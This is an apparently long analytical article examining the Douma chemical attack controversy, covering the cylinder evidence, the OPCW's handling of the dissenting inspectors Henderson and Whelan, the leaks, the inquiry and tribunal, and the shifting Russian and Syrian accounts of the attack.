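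The Douma cylinders are unlikely to have been fired from the ground. Jaysh al-Islam had paraded a "hell cannon", a type of improvised mortar that can fire projectiles of up to 800 kilograms. But such guns need a projectile that fits the barrel closely, and the cylinders had fixed fins that were wider than their bodies. The IIT's specialists also found no sign of a rocket motor.

To place the cylinders by hand, a team would have had to carry two assemblies, each weighing almost 300 kilograms and with fins 75 centimetres across, up several flights of stairs in two buildings during heavy shelling. At Location 2, they would finally have had to get the assembly through a narrow door or a small window. No witness to this or image of it has since come to light. The team would also have needed two suitable holes. Russia had suggested that these were made with crowbars, but the IIT found no evidence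 of tools and judged that the bent steel was inconsistent with their use.

The weight is less of an obstacle than the IIT suggests, because its figure assumes a full cylinder and includes the cradle, which a team could have carried up separately. An empty cylinder would have been much lighter, but it would not have had the frost that the IIT saw on video soon after the attack. So at Location 2 the team would have needed a cylinder with liquefied gas in it, and would have had to break off the valve on the terrace and get away from the gas.

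At Location 4, anyone staging the scene would have needed a flattened cylinder and a hole in the roof that matched its length almost exactly. They would then have put the cylinder on a bed away from the hole, although leaving it on the floor would have looked more like the result of a fall. Manual placement is still possible, but it is much less likely than a drop from low altitude that ended with an odd bounce.

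### Results that outsiders cannot check

The FFM's three expert studies remain unpublished, and the IIT relied on them for some of its figures, including the 125 metres per second that sets the upper limit at Location 4. The IIT reviewed and summarised the studies but did not release its own simulation files or name its experts. Henderson's files are not public either. Readers can calculate the speed of a falling cylinder themselves, but they have to rely on one side or the other for the effect of a 55-metre-per-second impact on reinforced concrete.

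New tests on the metal might have settled the question of the dents, but the cylinders are lost. Driving a replica into a concrete slab at 50 or 60 metres per second could still test Henderson's prediction about the cylinder's head directly. The IIT's report describes no such trial. The team's physical trials stopped at 16 metres because it wanted to test a drop from a neighbouring building.

In May 2023 the Berlin Group 21, which includes Robinson and the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, published a 50,000-word review that repeated the objections about the dents and the bounce. At the UN Security Council that July, Brazil asked the OPCW to respond to the review, according to Robinson's *Update on the OPCW-Douma Controversy, December 2023* (2023). Robinson wrote in his reply to the IIT that the OPCW had not responded.

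## How the internal dissent leaked and how the OPCW handled it

Most of what outsiders know about the disagreement inside the OPCW comes from papers by two men. Ian Henderson, a South African engineer, wrote the engineering assessment. Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist, wrote most of the first draft of the interim report and the minutes of the toxicology meeting. The OPCW's 2020 inquiry called them Inspector A and Inspector B. Henderson spoke publicly under his own name in early 2020. Whelan (2026) identified himself as Inspector B in an article for The Grayzone, a news site that has long taken the dissenters' side.

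Both joined the OPCW in its first years, rose to team leader, left and later returned on fixed-term contracts. Whelan's second contract began in September 2015 and expired at the end of its three-year term, though Syria later asked why the OPCW had ended it in the middle of the investigation.

### The substituted draft

Whelan had not done the training for field deployment, so he worked from the OPCW's command post in Damascus, where he planned the sampling and served as the mission's confidentiality officer. His draft was 115 pages long, according to Al-Bab's *Alex the Whistleblower*, and Henderson contributed two sections.

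In June 2018 managers prepared a much shorter version. Whelan saw it shortly before publication and protested to Bob Fairweather, the Director-General's chief of cabinet, that leaving out some facts had introduced "an unintended bias". He objected to the references to "high levels" of residues and to the cylinders as the "likely" source. He also objected to the term "reactive chlorine-containing chemical", which could mean any reactive substance with a chlorine atom in it. He wanted "a chemical containing reactive chlorine", which requires the chlorine itself to be reactive.

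Whelan won on all three points. The interim report of 6 July omitted the disputed phrases, and the final report used language that met his objections, including his term for the chemical. Al-Bab takes this as evidence that the OPCW did not suppress internal debate, and the wording supports that view. But Henderson later testified that the changes Whelan objected to had come without warning and contradicted what the team had agreed. They might well have been published if Whelan had not seen them in time.

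The emails from early July read more like ordinary editing. On 4 July one colleague suggested writing that the team was still assessing the cylinders' "possible trajectories". Another objected that this implied the cylinders had flown, which "at this stage we are not necessarily concluding". The team leader, Sami Barrek, accepted the point.

On 5 July, the day before publication, three American officials briefed the inspectors and argued that the Syrian government had carried out a gas attack. Henderson confirmed that he was there. Maté, a Grayzone journalist who supports the two men, reports in *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* that a dissenting inspector called the meeting "unacceptable pressure". When Syria asked about the meeting, the OPCW neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that its Executive Council had invited all member states to give the FFM relevant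 information and that the FFM met states on that basis.

The OPCW can legitimately receive information from governments. But the day before it published its interim report, it took a briefing from a government that had already bombed Syria over the incident. That was unwise unless the OPCW kept a record it could later show. The briefing had no visible effect on the report, which came out without the claim that the cylinders had probably released chlorine.

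### A paper nobody wanted to receive

The OPCW then assigned a "core team" to draft the final report. Henderson said only one member, a paramedic, had been to Douma. Syria asked the OPCW to confirm this, but its reply did not address the question. If Henderson is right, almost none of the people drafting the section on the cylinders had seen the holes, although they had the measurements and three commissioned studies.

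Henderson continued his own study with help from university professors. He says he finished it in January 2019, circulated a summary to colleagues for comment and began trying to submit it on 15 February. Henderson says Barrek refused it, "stating that he had been instructed not to accept it". The earliest attempt Bellingcat could find in the leaked emails dates from 27 February. On 28 February, Henderson left a copy at the OPCW's document registry. The final report came out on 1 March.

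In an email of 28 February, Sébastien Braha, by then the chief of cabinet, asked for the dissenting paper to be taken out of the registry at once, adding, "And please remove all traces, if any, of its delivery/storage/whatever". The dissenters' supporters read this as an order to destroy evidence. Bellingcat's explanation is that the registry was not supposed to hold papers from a confidential mission such as this one. That explains removing the paper but not removing the record of its delivery, which would have shown when the paper arrived and who had it.

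The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had the FFM keep a copy of the paper and had Henderson advised to give another to the IIT, which the OPCW was still setting up.

After the final report came out, Henderson asked to meet its drafters and the three outside experts to compare data and methods. He wrote that he had acknowledged he might be wrong. Managers turned him down. He says one senior manager warned him of "consequences" if he went over the manager's head to Arias, and others said his concerns would "play into the Russian narrative". His account is the only source for these remarks. But refusing a technical meeting was a damaging mistake either way, because another engineer could have asked him within minutes why he had simulated no drops from below 500 metres.

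### The leaks of 2019

On 13 May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published the engineering assessment on its website. The OPCW suspended Henderson two days later and had him escorted from the building, shortly before his contract was due to end.

Arias had known since March that an internal paper might have leaked. Russia may have had it by 26 April, when it sent the OPCW a critique that argued for manual placement in nearly the same words. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* sets the two texts side by side. The resemblance is hard to believe as a coincidence, but it does not show who passed the paper on.

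On 28 May Arias told member states that the FFM had examined and weighed the information in Henderson's paper, that three outside experts had reached the conclusions in the final report, and that the paper "pointed at possible attribution" and so belonged with the IIT. The first statement is hard to reconcile with Henderson's account that the team leader would not take the paper, and with its arrival the afternoon before publication. Arias may have meant that the FFM had considered the same measurements. Possible attribution was a poor reason for leaving the paper out, since the FFM itself published a finding that a cylinder had come through a roof.

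Meanwhile Whelan, who had left in August 2018, was trying to reach Arias. In March 2019 he wrote to complain that the final report had omitted the toxicologists' opinion that the symptoms did not fit chlorine. He got no answer, wrote again in April and offered to fly to the Netherlands. Braha's office wanted to see a further letter before considering a meeting. Whelan saw a conflict of interest in this because, he writes, Braha, the chief of cabinet, had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the airstrikes. Arias replied on 7 June without addressing the complaint, and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement.

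In August Whelan emailed two officials who had attended the toxicology meeting and asked them to raise the omission with Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who answered, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of this reply only years later, when the OPCW submitted it to a tribunal. That same August day, he says, the OPCW notified him that he was a suspect in the leak of Henderson's paper.

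As a former employee, Whelan had no right to meet Arias, and he was discussing protected information. But his complaint was specific, and Arias's staff could have checked within an hour whether the report mentioned the June meeting. Nobody explained to him why the report omitted it.

In October 2019, a former inspector using the name "Alex" presented documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. The Courage Foundation, an organisation close to WikiLeaks, had arranged the meeting. Al-Bab identifies Alex as Whelan. For more than a month, the public had only accounts from the panel and two invited journalists. According to Al-Bab (2019), WikiLeaks posted one email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December. It released ten documents in all.

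The delay in publishing the first draft helped Alex's case. He had reportedly said that the draft described Douma as "a non chemical-related event", and his supporters treated it as a suppressed verdict. When WikiLeaks published it, readers could see that a non-chemical cause was only one of two possibilities, and that the inspectors said they had too little evidence to decide between them. If the OPCW had released the draft and explained why it was shortened, the leak would have revealed much less. The toxicology minutes, by contrast, did contain what the dissenters had said they contained, and the OPCW's silence about them before the leak made the omission look worse.

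### The inquiry and its disputed facts

Arias opened an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality in July 2019. Melono, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, led it with two outside investigators (Melono, 2020). They interviewed 29 people, searched emails and examined a USB drive. Henderson did not take part. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures, so the investigators never interviewed him either.

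The OPCW published the results on 6 February 2020 in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality*. The two men's account comes from Henderson's written testimony to the UN, leaked emails and Whelan's later article.

| Question | The OPCW's account | The dissenters' account |
|---|---|---|
| Was Henderson in the FFM? | No, he gave it minor support from the Damascus command post | Yes, he joined five deployments to Douma and led sub-teams on three |
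| Who authorised his study? | An official whom he had misled, after the FFM leader had forbidden outside contacts | Senior managers, including the chief of cabinet |
| What had he not seen? | Witness interviews, laboratory results and the outside experts' studies | Managers shut him out and later refused a meeting with the experts |
| Did Whelan accept the interim report? | Yes, in writing | He stopped a doctored version, but the published one still omitted key findings |
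| When did most of the analysis take place? | After both had stopped work on the case | The evidence that mattered most to them was already in hand and was left out |

#### Henderson's place in the team

The investigators pointed out that Henderson's name did not appear in the mandates for FFM deployments. They also confirmed that he had helped to take samples at the hospital, measured one of the sites, helped to process the cylinders and later drawn up an inventory of the confidential material on them. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Syrian Mission to the OPCW cited a notification of 27 April 2018 in which the OPCW had added him to the list of team members due to visit a warehouse in Douma. The OPCW did not mention the notification in its reply, and repeated that only Inspector B had been a member of the FFM.

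Both documents can be accurate, because a notification lists for the host government who will visit a site, while a mandate determines who belongs to the mission. Braha's email of February 2019 also refers to Henderson as someone outside the FFM, and as Bellingcat observes, Braha had no reason to pretend in a message he did not expect to become public. Henderson was therefore probably not a formal member. Even so, "minor" is an odd description of his work, since he handled the two most important objects in the case. In another leaked email, an unnamed colleague protested that the denial of his membership was "pivotal in discrediting him and his work".

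#### Permission for the study

The OPCW has much better evidence than Henderson on whether he was authorised to consult outsiders. According to its report, Henderson contacted engineering companies in July 2018 without approval, and Barrek told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he engaged the professors anyway and let them believe the OPCW had hired them. More than a month later he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know of Barrek's instruction, and he promised to share only open-source material. He met the professors twice while on leave and corresponded with them from a personal Gmail account. The USB drive he gave them held files that the OPCW classified as Highly Protected, its top category.

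Henderson testified that he had told senior officials about his study from late summer onwards, and that Braha had said, "I don't see why both studies can't be done." Henderson took this as approval. The following February, Braha asked in an email why anyone had done such work "outside FFM authority", which suggests that Braha had not understood what he was agreeing to, if he made the remark at all. Henderson seems to have had some permission to make calculations, but even on his own account, a casual remark about two studies did not allow him to hand over classified files.

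The investigators said Henderson had shown his summary to at least seven staff members who had no need to know its contents. But Henderson said he had sent it to colleagues with relevant expertise for peer review, because he expected the findings to be unpopular. These were probably mostly the same people. He would not name them to the investigators, so nobody outside can judge how thorough the review was.

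According to the confidentiality report, the professors completed a report on only one of the two cylinders, whereas Henderson's paper reached a conclusion about both.

#### The evidence he lacked

Some of the evidence Henderson had not seen, such as the laboratory results on chlorinated phenols, was irrelevant to his argument about how steel struck concrete. But the witness interviews were relevant, because one of them gave a different explanation for the scorching he had attributed to a shell.

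The three experts' studies mattered most. The FFM consulted the experts in late 2018, after it had stopped using Henderson, and he finished his paper without their results. That is a good reason to treat the paper as incomplete, but it does not justify the decision to deny him a discussion with the experts afterwards.

#### Whelan's agreement

The OPCW says that Whelan "expressly confirmed in writing" that he agreed with the interim report. He does not dispute this in his 2026 article, where he calls himself the report's lead author. If he was also Alex, his agreement is awkward, because Alex told the journalist Jonathan Steele that most of the team thought both reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". But the interim report drew no conclusion about what had happened, so someone could consistently accept it as a holding statement in July 2018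 and reject the final report the following March.

The OPCW weakened its account of when Whelan left the team. It told the tribunal that he had completed his handover on 12 July, yet came to the FFM's offices every day in mid-July demanding to see member states' questions. Whelan says he asked once. He also quotes a June 2019 letter from Arias, which said he had remained on the team until he completed the handover "by 3 August 2018". If he was still on the team in mid-July, he was entitled, as lead author, to take an interest in questions about his report.

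#### Before and after

Whelan left six months before the final report came out, and by the OPCW's account Henderson had stopped supporting the FFM about a month before Whelan left. Much of the analysis did come later, as the OPCW says, including the engineering studies and the second round of laboratory results. But the inspectors had visited the two buildings, collected the environmental samples and consulted the first toxicologists before either man stopped work. Whelan's main complaint concerned an opinion the OPCW had obtained while he was there. Later evidence might have justified overruling that opinion, but not omitting it without explanation.

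### What the inquiry left out

The investigators did not examine whether Henderson or Whelan was right. The OPCW told Syria that the "scope of the investigation was not to assess the content of the information." The investigators also did not find out who had leaked the engineering assessment. Whelan had known of it before it appeared online, and a month earlier he had pointed a staff member to an article on the same website. The investigators did not think this was enough to show that he had passed it on, and they also thought the evidence against Henderson was insufficient. They held both men responsible for other disclosures, which they called "deliberate and premeditated".

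Arias went well beyond these findings when he briefed member states. He said the inspectors were "not whistleblowers" but people "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry gave no reasons for rejecting those conclusions, because nobody had asked it to assess them. They may still have been wrong, and the IIT later gave solid reasons for rejecting most of Henderson's argument.

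The official description of Henderson's paper had also changed. In May 2019 Arias described it as a staff member's document that contributed to a healthy internal debate and belonged with another team. Nine months later the OPCW called it "a personal document created without authorisation". New facts had emerged in between, including the contents of the USB drive, so the change was not necessarily dishonest. But it let Maté argue that officials were inventing a new reason each time. The OPCW could have said more plainly from the start that the paper came too late, that Henderson was not on the drafting team, and that three commissioned studies disagreed with it.

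The inquiry's report recommended only measures to protect confidential information, including compulsory training, annual declarations by staff and a review of the OPCW's confidentiality rules against those of six other international organisations. None would have given a dissenting inspector a technical hearing. Supporters of the two men kept asking for one, and an appeal published by the Courage Foundation urged Arias to meet the inspectors in person.

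### The tribunal ruling

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from future employment. He challenged this at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, a UN agency. The tribunal hears staff disputes from many international bodies. He won in late 2025, but the judgment drew little attention until he and Maté publicised it the following spring.

The judges set aside disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process, according to the summary of Kevork Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a podcast sympathetic to Whelan. They awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally sought €350,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026). Whelan's supporters called him vindicated, and he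 was vindicated on the fairness of the disciplinary process. But both sources, which agree on little else, report that the case did not decide what happened in Douma.

The case also brought out new documents, including an OPCW filing quoted in *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026). In it, the OPCW complained that Whelan's letters to Arias contained information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". Maté presents this as an admission of a cover-up. The quoted passage confirms the omission, which was already clear from comparing the leaked minutes with the report, but it does not explain why the OPCW left the information out. The filing is more damaging because it shows that the OPCW counted two letters to its own Director-General, about a possible flaw in a published report, among the breaches of confidentiality for which it punished Whelan.

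Al-Bab took the judges to have also called for the 2020 inquiry report to be withdrawn, but Maté mentions only the decision against Whelan. The report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

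## The Russian and Syrian accounts and how they spread

Russia denied the attack two days after it happened, more than a year before Henderson's paper became public. The leaks gave technical support to an existing claim by Russian and Syrian officials that the attack was staged, although the details of that claim had changed several times.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Syrian government | The media wing of Jaysh al-Islam fabricated the incident |
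| 9 April 2018 | Russia's ambassador to the UN | There was no gas, no poisoned patient and no body; somebody staged the video of the cylinder on the bed; rebels had a workshop for chemical munitions |
| 13 April 2018 | Russia's foreign and defence ministries | The White Helmets staged the attack under pressure from Britain |
| 26 April 2018 | Russia's ambassador to the OPCW | The hospital scenes were a provocation; rebels may have made toxic chemicals in "secret laboratories" |
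| 11 March 2019 | Syria, in a note to the OPCW | Somebody put the cylinder on the bed and opened its valve to leak gas |
| 26 April 2019 | Russia, in a note to the OPCW | Somebody probably placed both cylinders by hand; there may have been chlorine on them |
| 20 January 2020 | Russia and Syria, at an informal Security Council meeting | Nobody in the building was gassed; others brought the bodies there |

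Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, made most of the early claims in one speech, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8225th meeting* (2018). He said that Russian specialists had taken soil samples in Douma and found neither nerve agents nor substances containing chlorine. He also said that no resident they interviewed had confirmed an attack, that the hospital had admitted nobody with symptoms of poisoning, and that the specialists had found no bodies of poisoned people. Jaysh al-Islam had agreed to surrender only the morning before the speech, so the specialists had done all this in less than two days. Nebenzia asked the delegates speaking after him to assume that there had been no chemical attack, and he invited the OPCW to fly in, if possible the next day, to see the site.

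Russia accused Britain on 13 April, hours before the Western airstrikes. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told reporters that he had "irrefutable evidence" of a foreign secret service's involvement but offered none, according to Vice's *Russia says Syria chemical attack was false flag*. Igor Konashenkov, the defence ministry's spokesman, then named Britain. TASS's *Russian top brass reports it has proof of UK's involvement in Douma* reports his claim that London had pressed the White Helmets between 3 and 6 April to hurry, and had told them that Jaysh al-Islam was about to shell Damascus. In his account, the Syrian government would retaliate, which would give the White Helmets an opportunity to fake a chemical attack.

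Konashenkov's witnesses were two hospital workers who described a scene at the hospital. TASS quotes neither of them saying anything about Britain. Concord Monitor's *Russia says alleged chemical attack in Syria staged by UK* (2018) reported that Karen Pierce, Britain's ambassador to the UN, called the allegation against Britain "a blatant lie". In a long statement in January 2020, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW still blamed the White Helmets but did not repeat that allegation.

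### Which claims fit together

Some of these claims are compatible. The same group could have filmed a false scene at the hospital and carried cylinders into two buildings, with or without foreign encouragement, and a rebel store could have supplied the chlorine. But this would contradict Nebenzia's account, in which there was no chlorine.

Syria's note of March 2019 conflicts most clearly with the claim that there was no chemical attack. Syria argued that somebody had moved the cylinder at Location 4 onto the bed and that "the valve was opened to leak gas", according to the text in the OPCW's reply. Six weeks later Russia accepted that there might be chlorine on the cylinders. Bellingcat pointed out that even if someone released chlorine to frame the government, the FFM's finding still stands, because the FFM had to establish only whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon. Syria's note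 was in effect an argument about who released the chlorine. Yet in January 2020 both governments again maintained that there had been no chemical attack.

The account of the dead also changed. Nebenzia's specialists may have found no bodies on 9 April, because rescuers had taken them away for burial the day before. By 2020 Russia and Syria accepted that there had been bodies in the building and said that others had brought them there, which is consistent with the specialists finding none on 9 April.

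Bellingcat also found a contradiction between the medical accounts. Staff interviewed by the Russian defence ministry spoke only of ordinary injuries, fractures, and shrapnel and gunshot wounds. A doctor whom the British reporter Robert Fisk met in Douma blamed dust and a lack of oxygen. This point is weaker because a hospital under bombardment treats patients with many different conditions, and no one staff member sees them all.

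Russia gave two explanations for the hole in the roof at Location 4 in the same note. It cited traces of TNT as a sign of an explosion, and loose steel bars as a sign that somebody had widened the hole from outside. Somebody could have widened a shell hole, but Russia did not connect the two explanations. The OPCW replied that laboratories had found TNT in 20 samples, as one would expect after weeks of heavy fighting there.

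### The workshop and the yellow cylinder

In his speech of 9 April, Nebenzia said that the day before, Syrian troops had found a makeshift chemical munitions factory with German-made chlorine reagents in the village of Al-Shifuniya, near Douma. Syria later sent the FFM to a warehouse in Douma, and the inspectors also visited a suspected production plant. It is unclear whether either was the site Nebenzia meant.

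The plant was real, and held a 500-litre steel vessel in a tiled basin. The vessel had a heating jacket, three motors, mixing paddles and a hydraulically raised lid. Inspectors looking through the sight glass saw a brown paste on the paddles and walls. They found gloves and dust masks, but nothing to protect workers from toxic gas. According to the OPCW's final report, nobody could have made a nerve or blister agent from the chemicals present. Some of the chemicals could have been used to make hydrogen cyanide or cyanogen chloride, but these boil at 26 and 13 degrees Celsius, so they would be very difficult to handle in such a room. The chemicals and machinery were consistent with making explosives and propellants. The OPCW (2018) had called the evidence for explosives at the two sites "overwhelming" in the revised draft of its interim report.

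The inspectors saw one yellow cylinder at the warehouse. Syria said it contained chlorine, but they did not sample it because they thought touching the valve was too risky. They recorded that it differed from the cylinders at Locations 2 and 4 and that nobody had altered it. Syria complained that the FFM had played down the cylinder and a stock of hexamine, an ingredient of some explosives. It also accused the FFM of treating such chemicals as evidence of toxic weapons in some cases and as normal in others. The OPCW answered that the report listed the hexamine and included a photograph of the cylinder. It added that chlorine gas is not commonly used to make chemical weapons agents except together with phosphorus trichloride, which was absent.

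That reply did not address part of Syria's point. The rebels would not have needed to make chlorine to use it as a weapon, and a full cylinder in a rebel warehouse would mean that they had some. The National reported that the OPCW had rejected Syria's claim that the gas came from a rebel facility, but the FFM had found only that nobody had made chemical weapons at the two sites. The cylinder is therefore a possible source of chlorine under the staging hypothesis, although the inspectors could not confirm what was in it. It does not explain the steel cradles and tail fins, which this cylinder did not have.

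### The hospital video and the witnesses in The Hague

The video that most people saw first showed medics treating children in the hospital while a man hosed people down. Russia's case was strongest on this scene. Konashenkov's two witnesses said that strangers with cameras had burst in shouting about poison and drenched everyone, and that patients and their relatives had panicked. One witness gave the FFM a similar account, saying that a man from outside the hospital had come in shouting "Chemical! Chemical!", after which bystanders began undressing and washing people. The FFM also noted that none of the children in the photographs from the hospital appeared ill, although a video from a Civil Defence centre showed a boy of about five struggling to breathe.

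So the hospital video is poor evidence of gas, but the FFM did not base its chlorine finding on it. A false alarm at the hospital would also not explain the dead in the apartment building nearby.

On 26 April 2018 Russia and Syria presented residents and medics from Douma at a briefing in The Hague. The inspectors had entered Location 4 only the day before. Canada objected that the inspectors should have been able to interview such important witnesses first, and The Intercept (2018) likewise wrote that Russia had pre-empted their work. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, replied that the United States, Britain and France had not waited for the inspectors before firing missiles. He added that no representative of those three countries had come to listen (Shulgin 2018, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the OPCW*). Critics called the event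 an "obscene masquerade" (Browne, *Russia slammed for 'obscene masquerade' at OPCW*).

Russia has given inconsistent figures for the witnesses. In The Hague, Shulgin counted 17 Syrians and said that the FFM had already interviewed six of them. In its note a year later, Russia counted 16 and said the FFM had interviewed ten. In January 2020 Shulgin spoke of 13, perhaps meaning only those who appeared in the video. To protect witnesses, the OPCW would not confirm or deny that it had interviewed any of them. The FFM held only 13 interviews in Damascus, so if ten is right, most of the people it spoke to there also appeared at the Russian event.

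The best-known witness was Hassan Diab, an 11-year-old boy from the video. He said his family was in a basement when they heard people shouting to go to the hospital. They went there through a tunnel, and people poured cold water on him. One would expect a frightened child to be treated this way whether the alarm was true or false. His father went further, telling Russian television that militants had handed out dates, biscuits and rice to "all the participants". According to *Syrian war*, an article by the Australian broadcaster ABC News, The Intercept found that the interview had almost certainly taken place at a Syrian army site.

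RT, the Russian state broadcaster, first announced in a headline that witnesses of the Douma "attack" were speaking at the briefing in The Hague. Within 35 minutes it had changed the headline to one beginning "No attack, no victims, no chem weapons", turning a boy's account of cold water into a denial that anyone had died. RT also changed the opening, writing first that the witnesses had come to describe the events of 7 April and then that they had said the White Helmets' video was staged. News Sniffer's *No attack, no victims, no chem weapons* preserves both versions.

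The FFM treated these witnesses' public statements like any other open-source video, and its summary of its own interviews includes similar accounts from hospital staff who blamed smoke and dust. Shulgin nevertheless complained later that the FFM had "completely ignored" the witnesses.

### What three medics said after Assad fell

Two weeks after Assad fled, two doctors and a nurse from the hospital withdrew their earlier testimony, telling the news agency AFP that Syrian security officials had forced them to give false evidence (Abou Rahal, 2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*). Officials had summoned them to national security headquarters. Mohammed al-Hanash, an orthopaedic surgeon, said the officials told him they knew where his family was in Damascus. Hassan Oyoun, an intensive care specialist, said the investigator's gun lay on the table, pointing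 at him. Muwafaq Nisrin, a nurse who appears in the hospital video helping a girl in severe distress, said officials told the staff that no chemical attack had happened.

The surgeon said he tried to avoid lying outright by answering that he had been in the operating room, where nobody would have brought gas victims. He blamed the mild cases of suffocation on the earth banks around the hospital. Officials then asked all three to repeat their answers on camera, telling them the recording was for a committee working with the OPCW. The next day the three saw it on state television. Al-Hanash said somebody had cut passages and taken others out of context.

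The three also had to speak to the OPCW. According to the rest of the AFP story, which Jiji Press carried in Japanese (*Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024), they learned on 14 April 2018 that inspectors would interview them at a hotel in Damascus, and officials ordered them to record the conversation on a phone or a device in a pocket. Al-Hanash said he had to repeat the story the authorities wanted.

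If all three interviews went ahead, they make up almost a quarter of those the FFM held in Damascus. The OPCW refused to name its witnesses even to governments, but the government they most needed protection from was apparently listening to the recordings. Bellingcat worked out from the leaked first draft that the accounts of mass suffocation from dust came mainly from Damascus. Readers of the final report could not see this because the FFM had merged its interviews. Some of the medical workers in the Damascus group had said they were unaware of any chemical attacks in Syria, which is hard to believe of anyone working in a hospital there in 2018.

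The three medics retracted their accounts when people who had opposed Assad were in power, so they had an obvious reason to say that they had been given no choice but to support his government's story. AFP did not report that any of them had travelled to The Hague, so their evidence does not show that officials coerced the witnesses there. The published quotations also add little about the symptoms of individual patients. But the medics agree about the summons, the threats and the recordings, and their accounts explain why hospital staff under government control contradicted witnesses abroad. The testimony about smoke and dust now deserves much less weight than it seemed to in 2019, though some patients had no doubt breathed in dust from so much shelling.

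### From diplomatic notes to New York

Russia and Syria first set out their technical objections in notes to the OPCW, which had to answer them point by point. Russia asked the OPCW to make its nine-page critique an official document, and the organisation posted it about a month later, according to Al-Bab's *Russia issues new challenge to OPCW over Douma report* (2019). The Russian Federation (2019) also circulated it at the UN. The critique was measured in tone, and in it Russia questioned some of the OPCW experts' results but not their competence. Russia asked how 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine escaping through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated room could have killed so many people on the floors below. This was a sensible question in 2019. The OPCW answered that it lacked the information to relate the number of deaths to the amount of gas, and it did not publish its models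 of the gas flow until 2023.

After the leaks, Russia began to accuse the OPCW of fraud. On 20 January 2020 it convened an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session in which Security Council members can hear outside speakers. Nebenzia moderated, and the fullest account is the file he sent to the UN afterwards, Nebenzia (2020), *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General*. Shulgin told the meeting that drafting the final report without the inspectors who had been to Douma was "an explicit forgery". He said the OPCW's refusal to release the three expert studies of the cylinders, even without their authors' names, made Russia suspect that nobody had carried them out. He offered no evidence for this, but the claim would have been much harder to make if the OPCW had published the calculations.

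Henderson's tone was different. He said he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the matter. But he also said that by July 2018 the inspectors who had been to Douma had serious misgivings about whether there had been a chemical attack. This claim went well beyond his paper, which covered only how the cylinders had arrived. A footnote to his written statement said he had led the inspections of the Barzah research centre before and after Western missiles destroyed it. He drew no conclusion from this, though delegates would have known why it mattered.

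Maxim Grigoriev, the head of the Russian foundation, added 15 people from the hospital to his hundreds of local witnesses. He said that residents of the building had been there all day without noticing an attack, and that nobody within a kilometre had recognised any of the dead. He called this indisputable. This evidence is weak because he gathered it in a city where, according to the medics' later accounts, the security services were telling witnesses what to say. The claim about the dead is also hard to reconcile with the 43 names that the OPCW's investigators obtained. Bellingcat pointed out that if the dead were murder victims or corpses brought from elsewhere, their relatives would have had to keep silent while the people of Douma were scattering as refugees, beyond anyone's control.

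Twenty-two delegations spoke. By Nebenzia's own summary, they expressed support for the OPCW's work, and some were more worried about the leaks than about their contents. Several dismissed the discussion as part of a disinformation campaign. The United States objected in a published statement to the use of a Council meeting to weaken the OPCW's credibility, according to *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020). Jean Pascal Zanders, a veteran chemical weapons researcher, told Masterson that Russia's campaign had had little effect within the OPCW, where staff and most delegates know the subject well. He thought diplomats in New York knew less about the investigation and were easier for Russia to influence.

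After the meeting, Nebenzia had a letter circulated as an official UN document, which any member state can request. He attached Shulgin's speech, Henderson's statement and the Courage Foundation's appeals, so an inspector's complaint and a campaign group's letter were published under a UN document number.

In March 2020 Russia used the leaks to demand changes at the OPCW. Shulgin told its Executive Council that the Douma affair showed the FFM needed serious reform and that remote investigations "must be stopped once and for all" (Shulgin (2020), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). Douma is an odd case to cite against remote investigations, because the inspectors did go there. Banning them would let a government prevent any finding against it by refusing to let inspectors in, as Syria later did with the IIT.

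### The Working Group, the panel and the press

The engineering assessment reached the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media by post in a white envelope, as David Miller, a Bristol University professor and prominent member of the group, later recalled, according to Al-Bab. The group had already argued in its *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, listed on the university's research website, that in most countries OPCW employees who knew of a cover-up would be obliged to reveal it, whatever secrecy agreements they had signed.

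Henderson, an engineer, had compared two explanations and written of "a higher probability" that people had placed the cylinders by hand. The Working Group published his paper with a commentary claiming that staging was "beyond reasonable doubt". It added that staging had entailed mass murder, and that OPCW officials who suppressed the evidence were colluding in it, wittingly or not. On Twitter, Patrick Henningsen of the website 21st Century Wire declared the matter settled, called the attack a hoax and accused the United States, Britain and France of a war crime. Neither the Working Group nor Henningsen had new evidence about the cylinders. The claim grew more serious because each left out some of the doubt when repeating it.

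The Courage Foundation's panel reached people who would never have read 21st Century Wire. Bustani, six other panel members and 17 supporters signed its open letter of November 2019, which asked the OPCW to let all the inspectors speak freely. The signatories included the linguist Noam Chomsky, the film director Oliver Stone, a former Archbishop of Canterbury and a former French ambassador in The Hague. Few were specialists in chemical weapons or ballistics, and the panel conceded that it did not have "the technical competence to judge the merits of the contradicting studies". Their signatures therefore lend weight to the request for a hearing, but they are not evidence that Henderson's calculations are correct.

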